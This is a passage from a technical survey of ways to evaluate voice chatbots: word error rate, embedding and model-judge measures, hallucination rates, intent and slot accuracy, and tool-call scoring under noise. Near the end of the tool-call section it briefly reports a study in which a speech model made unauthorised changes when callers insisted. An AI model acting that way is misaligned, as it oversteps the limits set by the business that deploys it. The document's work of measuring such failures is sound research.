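In all three systems, the error rate on amounts was about twice the WER or more. The counts are small, but chance would not easily explain the gap between GPT-Live and each cascade.

Such an error can change the amount the chatbot uses in the negotiation. In one line, the haulier says "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". The recogniser lost the "five hundred" in 20 of 26 cascade calls. In 12 calls the chatbot's reply showed which amount it had used, and in 11 of those it was 18,000. GPT-Live used 18,500 in all seven calls where its reply showed the amount. All the recordings come from one speaker, so the exact rates may not hold for other callers.

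Entity accuracy detects errors only in the entities that testers choose to measure. If a user says "please don't send a package to fifteen Oak Street" and the recogniser drops "don't", entity accuracy is still 100% when the address is the only chosen entity. Choosing entities is fairly easy for a chatbot that takes orders, because the order system already specifies which fields it needs, but it is harder for open conversation. Testers must also decide how much an error in each entity counts. Baumgartner and colleagues count a wrong dosage and a mistyped name as one error each, though they acknowledge that the consequences differ.

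### Distance between embeddings

Measures based on embeddings compare whole sentences, so nobody has to list the important words. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Developers train these models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the angle between two arrows indicates how much the meanings differ. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, turned this into a score for transcripts:

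Semantic distance = 1 − (r · t) ÷ (|r| × |t|)

Here r is the embedding of the reference and t is that of the transcript. The product r · t multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |r| and |t| are the lengths of the arrows. The distance is zero when both arrows point the same way. In their example, the speaker says "This is a cat". The transcripts "This is the cat" and "This is a cap" both have a WER of 25%, but the first, whose error is harmless, has a distance of 0.0077, while the second has a distance of 0.0157.

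The measure probably works badly on the delivery request. "Fifteen" and "fifty" occur in much the same sentences and the other seven words are identical, so the two embeddings should nearly coincide. None of these studies tested that exact pair, but several related tests point the same way:

- Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with one answer that said 20% and another that said 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, because the model also has to represent which is larger.
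- In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), the similarity of two numbers' embeddings followed their written form more closely than their value in 19 of 24 models. "Fifteen" and "fifty" look alike.
- *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that adding "not" to a long sentence about funding left the similarity at 0.98 out of 1. One word should matter more in a short request, but the example shows that a reversed meaning can leave the score almost unchanged.

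The distance also has no natural cut-off between harmless and harmful errors. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, had five people label whether each recognition error changed the meaning, then tested two embedding-based measures against the labels. Even at the cut-off that worked best on those same errors, at least 70% of the errors each measure flagged were harmless.

### A model as judge

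A language model can also read the reference and the transcript and decide whether the meaning survived. The simplest scoring rule is a yes-or-no decision for each transcript:

Meaning error rate = transcripts judged to change the meaning ÷ all transcripts

In *Interactive ASR* (2026), such a judge's verdicts on 120 transcripts correlated at 0.83 with the average verdict of 28 people. The correlation for individual experts was 0.81.

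A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which error did the damage. Gu and colleagues therefore have the judge examine each error separately, together with the ten utterances before and after it. Fixed rules then turn its answers into a label, "consequential" or "inconsequential", and only consequential errors count:

Semantic impact error rate = word errors in consequential segments ÷ words spoken

If the judge classifies the house number as important, the transcript with "fifty" scores 12.5% and the one with "um" scores zero. Gu and colleagues found a similar pair of real transcripts from a TED talk. One recogniser dropped the "not" from "you have not changed the story" and had a WER of 8%. Another kept the "not" but added two filler words and had a WER of 17%. The second recogniser had the lower semantic impact error rate.

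The F1 score measures how well each method agreed with the human labels. It combines the share of flagged errors that were harmful with the share of harmful errors that the method flagged. The detailed method scored 0.84, a direct question to the same model 0.75, and the two embedding-based measures 0.33 and 0.38.

Judges still make mistakes, and these vary from judge to judge. With the same rules, GPT-5.5 found 73% of the harmful errors, and 87% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.6-Luna found 89%, but only 71% of its flags were correct. Their F1 scores are almost equal, yet GPT-5.6-Luna flagged nearly 50% more errors. A developer who switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6-Luna between two tests could wrongly conclude that the recogniser had got worse.

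The Voice Code Bench leaderboard deals with this by using one fixed version of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, as its judge and publishing the rules. Anyone can then repeat the scoring, although the judge can still make the same mistakes every time. The choice of judge seems to matter less for entities. Deciding whether a transcript contains a certain phone number is a much narrower task than deciding whether it preserves the meaning. Baumgartner and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge and got 87.6% for Whisper and 78.6% for Parakeet, within 0.3 points of the leaderboard's scores. People who checked 200 of GPT-5.5's decisions agreed with all of them, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%.

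Judges may also be less reliable in languages with little training data. In *WAXAL* (2026), a judge's ratings of how much meaning survived had a correlation of 0.71 with those of native speakers of Akan and Amharic, on only 99 samples.

### Agreement with human readers

Two related studies compared these measures with human choices. People read a reference and two transcripts, then picked the better transcript. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used an existing set of such choices for French. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) collected new ones for English from readers who did not hear the audio. The table shows how often each measure gave the better score to the transcript the readers picked, counting only pairs on which all readers agreed.

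| Measure | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 75% |
| Character error rate | 77% | 86% |
| Best embedding-based measure | 90% | slightly above 86% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 94% | not tested |

WER came last in both languages, perhaps partly because it often gives two transcripts the same score, and a tie can't match a preference. In English, the best embedding-based measure beat character error rate by a margin so small that it could be due to chance.

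The best results also depend on the choice of model. In French, embedding-based measures agreed with readers 59% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the testers combined its output into one list of numbers. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, agreed with readers 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

These preferences are an imperfect standard for a chatbot. The readers in the English study were also choosing text that was more fluent and easier to understand, qualities an order system doesn't need. Character error rate matches readers' choices quite well, but it still gives a better score to the transcript that sends the package to number 50.

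There are also reasons to keep WER. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) point out in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* that few researchers have adopted the alternatives and that measures based on word importance may not perform better. In their study, 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers found captions with a WER of about 2% or 5% clearly more understandable than those with about 10% or 15%, but their ratings did not clearly separate 2% from 5%, or 10% from 15%. This suggests that WER is good enough to reject a poor recogniser but less useful for choosing between two similar ones.

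### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes write fluent text that has no basis in the audio, which researchers call a hallucination. WildASR, the benchmark that Tay and colleagues published in March 2026, measures how often this happens. Besides altered audio and different groups of speakers, it includes utterances of fewer than six words, recordings cut off in mid-sentence or mid-word, and sentences that mix two languages. For these three conditions it reports:

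Hallucination error rate = recordings with invented content ÷ all recordings

The measure comes from Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*. They had GPT-4o mini compare each transcript with the reference and label it as a hallucination, another kind of error or no error. These are the WildASR results for English:

| Recogniser | Short: WER | Short: hallucinations | Cut off: WER | Cut off: hallucinations |
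|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 38.7% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 12.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 39.8% | 21.4% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.7% | 23.3% | 13.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 27.3% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 35.4% | 15.3% | 10.5% |
| Nova 2 | 43.2% | 36.3% | 13.5% | 7.8% |
| Scribe V1 | 57.2% | 38.5% | 12.9% | 10.9% |

On short utterances, Nova 2 has nearly the same WER as Whisper but hallucinates content in 36% of recordings, compared with 21% for Whisper. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest WER but only the fourth-highest hallucination rate.

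WER is calculated per word and the hallucination rate per recording. Tay and colleagues interpret Nova 2's results on Chinese mixed with English, where the error rate was 33.7% and the hallucination rate 68.4%, as substantial fabrication. But a few invented words in each of many recordings would produce the same pattern. Whisper showed the opposite pattern on short Japanese utterances, with a character error rate of 154% and a hallucination rate of only 9.4%, which can happen when a few recordings produce very long invented passages.

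It is also hard to tell mishearing from inventing. In the tests by Atwany and colleagues, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of transcripts, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 71%. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little.

Fluent words that the user never said are worse for a chatbot than garbled ones because they look like a real request. Suppose the connection fails after the user says "please send a package to". One recogniser outputs "please sand a pack itch too", which has a WER of 80%. The language model can detect the error and ask the user to repeat the request. Another recogniser outputs "please send a package to my home address". Its WER is lower, at 60%, but the chatbot now has a complete order that the user never gave.

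In WildASR, one recogniser turned "no I can" into "no I can't", and another continued the fragment "so Putin took the" with an invented sentence. Atwany and colleagues give an example in which Whisper transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you.", which a chatbot could take as the end of the call.

Hallucinations can be more common in difficult audio, though not in every kind. Atwany and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on 0.3% of clean audiobook recordings and 0.4% of noisy ones. The rate was 15.8% on recordings from home environments and 49.8% on audio deliberately altered to cause errors.

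Entity accuracy can miss these inventions. If the user never gave an address, the reference doesn't contain one, so an invented address doesn't lower the score. The error on amounts does count inserted values, and a test that includes interrupted requests should also count invented addresses.

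## Intent accuracy, slots and tool calls

A misheard number causes harm when the chatbot acts on it, so testers can score how the system interpreted the request instead of which words it recognised. Researchers were already comparing these two kinds of accuracy in 1996. Scoring the interpretation also works for speech-to-speech systems, which have no transcript to check.

### Intents, slots and exact match

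In a traditional voice assistant, a classifier picks the intent from a fixed list and another model fills in the slots. The basic score for intents is:

Intent accuracy = requests with the right intent ÷ all requests

Slots need two scores, because a system can fill a slot wrongly or leave it empty:

Slot precision = correctly filled slots ÷ slots the system filled

Slot recall = correctly filled slots ÷ slots the user gave

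Slot F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Exact match is the strictest score. It is the share of requests for which the intent and every slot are right. These are the scores for three possible readings of "please send a package to fifteen Oak Street":

| Intent and slots the system extracts | Intent | Slot precision | Slot recall | Slot F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deliver, number 15, Oak Street | right | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
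| deliver, number 50, Oak Street | right | 50% | 50% | 50% | no |
| deliver, no number, Oak Street | right | 100% | 50% | 67% | no |

Intent accuracy is perfect for all three readings, so a tester who reports only this metric will miss the wrong address. Slot F1 is lower for the wrong number than for the missing one, because a wrong value lowers both precision and recall. This ranking is right for a delivery, since a missing number is easier to notice than a wrong one.

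However, F1 depends on how the developer divides up the slots. If the whole address is a single slot, "50 Oak Street" scores zero instead of 50%, so you can't use F1 to compare two systems with different slot lists. Exact match doesn't have this problem, but it gives one wrong digit the same score as a completely misunderstood request.

### Rare intents

Plain accuracy can also hide the failure of an entire intent. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, test phone agents for a fictional bank that can freeze, cancel, replace or activate a credit card. Suppose such a bank gets 1,000 calls, and noise affects only the requests to freeze a card, perhaps because people make them from the street after a theft. The numbers here are invented:

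| Intent | Calls | Right on clean audio | Right in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | 600 | 594 (99%) | 594 (99%) |
| Replace | 300 | 294 (98%) | 294 (98%) |
| Cancel | 80 | 76 (95%) | 76 (95%) |
| Freeze | 20 | 18 (90%) | 8 (40%) |
| **Accuracy over all calls** | | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| **Average of the four intents** | | 95.5% | 83.0% |

More than half of the callers who need to block a stolen card now fail, but overall accuracy drops by one point. The macro average, which counts every intent equally, drops by 12.5 points.

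The macro average, however, relies heavily on small samples. One extra failure among the 20 "freeze" calls changes it by 1.25 points. It also doesn't account for how dangerous an error on each intent is, so it would change just as much if the rare intent were a harmless one, such as a request for a joke. A bank should probably look at the rate for "freeze" directly, and collect many more than 20 recordings of it.

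Some test sets contain the same number of requests for every intent, which makes the two averages identical. For example, the dataset in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) has 30 test requests for each of 150 intents. A score on such a set doesn't predict the share of real calls that a system will handle, because real callers make some requests more often than others.

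### Requests the system should reject

Callers also ask for things that are not on the list. A classifier that must always choose one of its intents will then choose a wrong one. Larson and colleagues collected 1,200 such out-of-scope requests, for example "how are my sports teams doing", and measured:

Rejection recall = out-of-scope requests rejected ÷ all out-of-scope requests

A classifier based on the language model BERT had the highest intent accuracy on ordinary requests, 96.9%, but it rejected only 40.3% of out-of-scope requests. With 150 more out-of-scope examples in its training data, it rejected 59.2%. The highest rejection rate for any system was 66%.

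Testers also need to measure how many valid requests a system rejects, because a system that rejects everything has perfect rejection recall. Larson and colleagues consider these false rejections less serious because the user can try again. That seems right for typed text, but on a noisy street the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first, and a caller whose card has been stolen has little time to keep trying.

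Noise probably makes false rejections more common, too. One way to reject requests is to turn away any for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. If the developer sets this threshold on clean text and recognition errors then lower the classifier's confidence, valid requests will fall below it. The 2019 tests used only typed text, so they don't show how large this effect is.

*Reject or Not?* (2025), which covers voice assistants in the home, argues that most research improves intent recognition and pays too little attention to "how to correctly say no". Newer models are still worse at recognising when not to act. Laskar and colleagues tested three of them on spoken requests, only some of which required a tool call. Qwen3-Omni decided correctly in 92.7% of the cases that needed a tool and 43.9% of those that didn't. The figures were 74.1% and 58.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live,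 and 85.2% and 73.1% for GPT-Realtime-1.5.

Speech adds a kind of out-of-scope request that typed text doesn't have, a valid command spoken by the wrong person. In one part of *Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026), the user says "navigate home" while another voice says "set temperature to 72". The best system tested, a cascade of Whisper and Google's Gemma 3 27B, chose the right tool 50.5% of the time, compared with 87.9% on short, direct commands from one speaker.

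To score a rejection, a tester has to check what the system did as well as what it said. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) points out that a chatbot can stay silent while a task runs in the background. It recommends a written rule for when the chatbot may act, and a log showing that the chatbot changed nothing when it wasn't allowed to act.

### Correct or merely stable

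With matched clean and stressed recordings, a tester can also measure whether the prediction stays the same:

Stability = requests with the same prediction on clean and stressed input ÷ all requests

A company can compute stability on thousands of its own calls without labelling them. But stability doesn't measure accuracy. A bank's chatbot that classifies every call as a request to activate a card is 100% stable, and it is right on 60% of the calls in the table above. Stability can also fall because the system improved, for instance when a noise filter corrects an error that the system made on the original recording.

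A tester who does have the correct answers can separate three kinds of change: right to wrong, wrong to right, and one wrong answer to another. Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2023), in *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding*, found a way to count them without recording any speakers. Their method starts from written requests that already have labels for intents and slots:

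1. A speech synthesiser reads the written request aloud.
2. A speech recogniser turns the audio back into text, which now contains whatever errors it made.
3. The intent and slot models process both the original text and the new one.
4. A program compares the two predictions with each other and with the correct label, and sorts every change into one of the three groups.

They applied this to 2,974 English commands for virtual assistants, with Whisper as the recogniser. Intent accuracy fell from 88% to 82% with one synthesiser and to 84% with another. Slot F1 fell from 80% to 61% with both. These are the changes for the first synthesiser, where a change in any slot counts as a change for the whole request:

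| Change after back-transcription | Intent | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 176 | 507 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 36 | 227 |
| Wrong to right | 16 | 26 |
| No change | 2,746 | 2,214 |

Stability was 92% for intents and 74% for slots. Slots were less stable because they contain the names and numbers that recognisers get wrong, whereas several words in a request usually point to the same intent. Formatting may explain some of the loss. The most frequent differences included "10" for "ten" and "4" for "four", which can cause slot errors even though the word was recognised correctly.

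The table also shows why Kubis and colleagues object to subtracting one accuracy from the other. Recognition errors broke 176 correct intents but happened to correct 16 wrong ones, so the net loss is 160. The difference also leaves out the 36 changes from one wrong intent to another, which can still matter to a caller. Suppose a caller whose card has been stolen says "freeze my card", and the bank's chatbot mistakes this for a request to replace the card. The bank will at least deal with the card. If noise makes the chatbot hear a request to activate the card instead, accuracy is still zero, but the thief can go on using it.

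They propose six robustness measures, which differ in how they treat these cases. A change from one wrong answer to another can count as a failure or be left out. A lucky change from a wrong answer to the right one can count as a failure, count as a success or be left out. All six measures cover only the requests whose text changed, about 1,150 of the 2,974. The intent stayed the same in 80% of those requests, and the slots in 34%. On this data, the choice of measure matters little for intents, where the six scores range from 80% to 83%. For slots, they range from 34% to 42%.

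The method can also show which recognition errors do the most harm. Kubis and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to estimate from the differences between the two texts whether the prediction would change. Of the 20 errors it ranked as most harmful, 14 to 16 were not among the 20 most frequent. A developer who fixes the most common errors first may therefore gain little.

Synthetic speech is the method's weak point. With Whisper, robustness scores on real recordings and synthetic speech differed by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Kubis and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech is an adequate substitute. But with wav2vec 2.0 in place of Whisper, the intent stayed the same in 70% to 73% of the changed texts from synthetic speech and in only 59% of those from real recordings, according to the paper's appendix. It seems that clear synthetic voices can make a weak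 recogniser look more robust than it would be with real callers.

The published method also adds no noise. A tester who wants to know how a chatbot performs in cafés can mix in café noise after the first step, then compare the result with both the clean synthetic version and the text.

### Tool calls in place of intent labels

Chatbots built on language models often have no intent classifier. The developer gives the model a list of tools, and the model writes a call such as "create delivery, number 50, Oak Street". The choice of tool serves as the intent, and the arguments (the values in the call) serve as the slots. A request may require several calls, and their order can matter.

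Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceAgentBench*, score these parts separately. Their benchmark has 6,134 synthetic spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. It checks whether the model names the right tool, whether the call has the required format, and whether the arguments are correct, which a model judge decides. These are the English results for a cascade of Whisper and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had the best average score for arguments:

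| Type of request | Right tool | Valid format | Right arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, tool given | 100.0% | 92.4% | 72.0% |
| One call, tool chosen from a list | 98.9% | 90.8% | 78.8% |
| Several independent calls | 94.3% | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| Call after a longer dialogue | 97.7% | 93.4% | 61.6% |
| Several calls that depend on each other | 82.5% | 42.5% | 10.0% |

The last row covers requests such as booking a cab, where the model first has to look up the user's location. Every system did badly on these. The highest score for arguments was 14.8%, from a cascade with a much smaller language model, but there are only 80 such requests in English, so the difference between 10% and 14.8% could be chance.

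Tool-selection accuracy can be almost meaningless on its own, because an order system can't act on an invalid call. Qwen2.5-Omni named the right tool for 99.9% of the simplest requests but wrote a valid call for only 1.7% of them.

In the Indian languages, the same Llama cascade's average score for arguments fell from 60.6% to 39.2%. Much of this drop was due to speech recognition errors. When Jain and colleagues gave the cascades correct transcripts, the scores for arguments rose by at least 24% in the languages other than Hindi. A recogniser made for Indian languages recovered roughly half of the loss due to recognition errors in most of these languages.

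The benchmark also includes harmful requests, which the model should refuse. The best refusal rate in English was 59.6%, even with instructions to refuse them. Without those instructions, the refusal rates of two of the cascades fell to about a quarter. Jain and colleagues did not add background noise, so VoiceAgentBench measures how well systems call tools from clear speech, but not how much their performance drops in worse conditions.

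Results from 2026 show the same gap between choosing a tool and getting the whole call right. Negi and colleagues cite the report on NemotronLabs VoiceChat, a speech-to-speech model whose F1 score for tool selection was 82.5%, while only 33.0% of its calls had the right tools and all the right arguments. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models under the conditions of a cascade. Six of them were within 6.4 points of each other on tool selection, but their overall scores differed by up to 24.4 points, mostly because of argument values, the order of actions, compliance with rules and what the models said around the calls.

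A voice chatbot can score low on whole tool calls even when it has a correct transcript. On *Audio2Tool* requests with a parameter, such as "set the temperature to 72", a cascade of Whisper and Gemma 3 12B chose the right tool 75.2% of the time but got the whole call right only 9.7% of the time (exact match). When Gemma received the correct text instead of Whisper's transcript, the figures were 78.3% and 12.3%. Nearly all of the exact-match failures would therefore have happened without speech recognition errors. Some may come from the scoring, which requires every argument to equal the reference after some automatic clean-up.

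*Audio2Tool* also requires the tools to be called in the reference order. This makes sense for the cab example, but not for "defrost the windshield and find a charger", where either order is correct. A fairer rule would enforce the order only where one call needs the result of another.

### Tool calls under noise

Laskar and colleagues ran the most direct test of how speech and noise affect tool calls. They took two existing sets of written requests with known correct calls, had three synthesisers read them in male and female voices, and mixed in noise from places such as cars, cafés and kitchens. On Confetti, the set that tests whether the whole call is right, they compared typed text, direct audio and a cascade that used OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe:

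| Model | Typed text | Direct audio | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Scores fell by between 1.8 and 4.8 points when clear speech replaced text. Adding noise at SNRs from 20 dB down to 5 dB then made only a modest difference. Vague wording lowered scores far more. Qwen3-Omni's score fell by 24.6 points when the typed requests used phrases like "this airport" instead of naming the airport, although the earlier conversation still contained the missing detail.

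This is weaker evidence of robustness to noise than it looks. Laskar and colleagues tested only Qwen3-Omni with noise, and the noise seems to have been mild. On the audio from one synthesiser, Whisper's word error rate was 4.8% without noise and between 7.2% and 7.4% at all four noise levels. If 5 dB is no harder for a recogniser than 20 dB, tool-call accuracy probably wouldn't fall much either. Pahwa and colleagues, who used babble, mechanical hum and sudden noises at 15, 5 and −5 dB, report that performance deteriorated significantly. Both results could hold if most of the harm occurs below 5 dB or comes from other voices, but nobody has run the same models on both tests.

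The scoring may also hide some errors. Laskar and colleagues require numbers to match exactly, but they score text arguments with a model that measures how well two texts agree. If the order system stores the address as text, "fifty Oak Street" could receive partial credit.

A small drop in the average can also hide many individual changes, as it did in back-transcription. Laskar and colleagues counted the cases in which a model's call was exactly right for the typed request and wrong for the spoken one. Out of 1,878 spoken requests (313 requests in six voices), they found 229 for Gemini, 254 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 329 for Qwen3-Omni. These rates of 12% to 18% are several times the drop in the average score. Part of the difference arises because the counts and the average use different scoring rules. The rest presumably comes from requests that were wrong when typed and right when spoken,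 and from ordinary variation between runs. A tester can separate the effect of noise from this variation by running the clean audio twice and using the stability between those two runs as the baseline.

In 40% to 57% of these failures, the model chose the right tool and the right fields but filled in a wrong value, as with "fifty". In another 26% to 37%, it made the wrong decision about whether to call a tool. Better speech recognition would help with the wrong values, but perhaps not with deciding when to call a tool.

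*SpeechGym* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) found a larger effect in longer conversations. Qwen3-Omni handled the same customer service tasks by text and by speech. It used a wrong name, number or similar value in 32% of the spoken conversations and 2% of the typed ones. The rate of tool errors rose from 26% with text to 42% with speech. Often the model misheard an order number, the database rejected the call, and the model repeated the same call until it ran out of steps.

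When the order system rejects a call, the chatbot can at least detect that something is wrong. But 50 Oak Street may well exist, and then the system accepts the call and reports success. Counting tool errors therefore misses the mistakes that send packages to the wrong house, so a tester has to compare the call's arguments with what the user said.

Fan and colleagues also saw the model make unauthorised changes when callers insisted. They suggest that an emotional tone influences the model more in audio than in a transcript, though they did not compare the two. After they trained the model with rewards for successful tool calls and completed tasks, the share of tasks with unauthorised changes fell from 23% to 10% on a separate benchmark.

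### Whether intent accuracy is obsolete

Intent accuracy arguably suits an older generation of assistants. People can say anything to a chatbot built on a language model, and no list of intents covers open conversation. Even where a list exists, the choice of a single correct label can be arbitrary. *Audio2Tool* includes remarks such as "I'm freezing", from which the car should infer the right action. The best system chose the expected tool for such remarks 33.4% of the time, but a driver might be equally happy if the car asked whether to turn up the heating.

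Laskar and colleagues give a clearer example of a label that is too narrow. A user asks for the capital of Jamaica, and the model correctly answers Kingston. The answer counts as wrong because the reference label is a call to a search tool.

However, many voice chatbots have a closed list of intents. The bank agent of Meyer and colleagues can do four things to a card, and a phone menu has as many intents as it has options. The company knows the consequences of each mistake and can count the errors for each intent without a model judge. For such a system, intent accuracy is still a good measure as long as the tester reports it for each intent and includes requests that the system should reject. If every intent has its own tool, the share of correctly chosen tools measures the same thing.

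Intent accuracy is less useful for comparing good systems, because they mostly choose the right tool for simple requests and differ in the arguments they give it. For the delivery service, how accurately the chatbot captures street numbers under noise is much more informative than how often it recognizes that a caller wants a delivery.

All of these measures handle clarifying questions poorly. In another of Laskar and colleagues' examples, a user wants a hotel in Portland and the model asks for the dates. The reference answer is an immediate search, so the question counts as an error. The problem gets worse in noise, because "Did you say fifteen or fifty?" is often the best response to an unclear number. A test that requires an immediate tool call gives that question the same score as an order sent to the wrong house. Some of the decisions that Laskar and colleagues counted as wrong may have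 been sensible questions like these.

A correct tool call also doesn't prove that the package is on its way. *Voice Agents* (2026) distinguishes between producing a call, sending it and establishing what happened afterwards. The scores for intents, slots and arguments cover only the call itself.

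## Response appropriateness and who judges it

A chatbot can place the right order and still reply badly, for instance by reading out a confirmation record too long to follow by ear. Asking whether the user said "fifteen" or "fifty" can be a good reply even though it places no order. To score the reply itself, testers need a definition of a good reply and a human or automatic judge to apply it.

### What makes a reply appropriate

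Response appropriateness combines several qualities, and a single score doesn't show which one is missing. Testers can score at least five of them separately. For each quality, the table gives a reply to the delivery request that lacks it:

| Quality | Reply that lacks it | One way to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | "Oak is a popular wood for furniture." | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| Factual correctness | "It will arrive today", when delivery takes two days | Comparison with a known answer |
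| Safety | The phone number of the person who lives at the address | Share of harmful requests refused |
| Fitness for listening | A numbered list of eleven delivery options | Rating of how natural the reply sounds |
| Asking when information is missing | "It's on its way to 50 Oak Street", after noise hid the number | Share of incomplete requests that lead to a question |

A model can do well on one quality and badly on another. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave assistants the same harmful requests in typed and spoken form. LLaMA-Omni, an open model, refused 98% of the typed requests and 11% of the spoken ones. Its average rating on ordinary open-ended questions fell much less, from 4.39 out of 5 when they were typed to 3.70 when they were spoken.

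That refusal rate comes from a program that looks for set phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This works for clear speech, but in a noise test the program could count "Sorry, I cannot hear you" as a refusal, which would make a chatbot that understands less look safer.

Making replies suitable for listening is a separate problem because language models learn mostly from written text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted low-scoring replies in casual conversation by cause in *TELEVAL*, a benchmark of spoken Chinese. For Xiaomi's Mimo-Audio-Instruct, 16 of 19 such replies had the wrong form, for example too much formatting, repetition or analysis. The same model scored highest of the twelve they tested for safety and morality.

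### Similarity between replies

Response consistency is easier to measure than appropriateness, because a program can compare the replies to clean and stressed input without knowing what a good reply would be. The simplest comparisons count shared words. One uses the WER formula, with the reply to clean input as the reference. Another is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in both replies in the same order, with gaps allowed:

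ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the shared series ÷ total words in both replies

Suppose the chatbot answers the clean request with "Your package will go to fifteen Oak Street". These are three possible replies to the noisy version:

| Reply to the noisy request | WER against the clean reply | ROUGE-L | Good for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your package will go to fifty Oak Street | 12.5% | 0.88 | no |
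| I'll send it to fifteen Oak Street | 50% | 0.53 | yes |
| Did you say fifteen or fifty? | 87.5% | 0.14 | yes, if the number was unclear |

Both measures rank the replies in the wrong order. Embeddings help with the second reply, since "I'll send it" and "your package will go" mean much the same here. Testers usually report cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the semantic distance used for transcripts. Cosine similarity probably has the same weakness with numbers, so the first reply would still score very high.

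Comparing the reply with a model answer that a person wrote in advance doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) points out that most conversations allow many good replies, and that good replies nobody thought of score poorly against a small set of model answers.

Sometimes the reply should change even though the words stay the same. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user says "You really thought of everything", once happily and once angrily. Thanking the user is appropriate only in the happy version, so a chatbot that gives the same reply both times gets one of them wrong.

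### Consistent replies that are bad

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, measured both consistency and appropriateness, and the two give contradictory rankings. Their benchmark, Chat-Audio Attacks, has 360 sets of recordings. Each set starts from an English sentence of about ten words, taken from television series or volunteers' recordings. A synthetic voice reads the sentence clearly, which gives the clean version. The other versions change one thing:

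- **Content (360 clips):** a word or two changes, such as "recommendations" for "suggestions".
- **Emotion (240 clips):** the voice takes on the opposite emotion, or music with the opposite mood plays behind it.
- **Audible noise (360 clips):** natural sounds, industrial sounds or other people.
- **Inaudible noise (360 clips):** a tone at 15 or 22,000 hertz, outside the range of human hearing.

Adding the 360 clean recordings brings the total to 1,680 clips. Yang and colleagues call all the changes attacks, but they did not compute any of them to defeat a particular model, so most are closer to natural stress.

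They evaluated six models in three ways. A program compared the replies to clean and altered audio by WER, ROUGE-L and cosine similarity. GPT-4o rated transcripts of the replies from 1 to 5, including how coherently each one answered the original sentence. Five university students also rated coherence. The table averages the program's and GPT-4o's results over the eight kinds of change:

| Model | WER between replies | Cosine similarity | Coherence, clean | Coherence, altered |
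|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117% | 0.35 | 4.45 | 3.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 133% | 0.29 | 3.58 | 3.03 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 75% | 0.59 | 3.50 | 3.03 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 139% | 0.52 | 3.46 | 2.69 |
| SpeechGPT | 178% | 0.19 | 2.39 | 1.44 |
| SALMONN | 101% | 0.68 | 2.13 | 1.80 |

GPT-4o's replies were the most coherent overall, even though their wording changed so much that the WER between replies to clean and altered audio was above 100% for every kind of alteration. SALMONN's replies stayed the most similar in meaning, so a developer choosing by cosine similarity would have picked it. But its replies were already poor on clean audio and had little room to get worse. The students also rated GPT-4o's replies to clean audio higher, giving them 4.33 and SALMONN's 2.04.

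Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is the most resilient of the six models, which is right if resilience means the score under stress. But when GPT-4o was the judge, its own score fell the most, by about one point, compared with a third of a point for SALMONN. Qwen2-Audio had the largest drop in the students' ratings.

The consistency scores lack a baseline. Yang and colleagues do not report how much a model's replies differ between two runs on the same clean recording. As with tool calls, a second clean run would separate the effect of the stress from ordinary variation:

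Loss of consistency = similarity of two clean replies − similarity of clean and stressed replies

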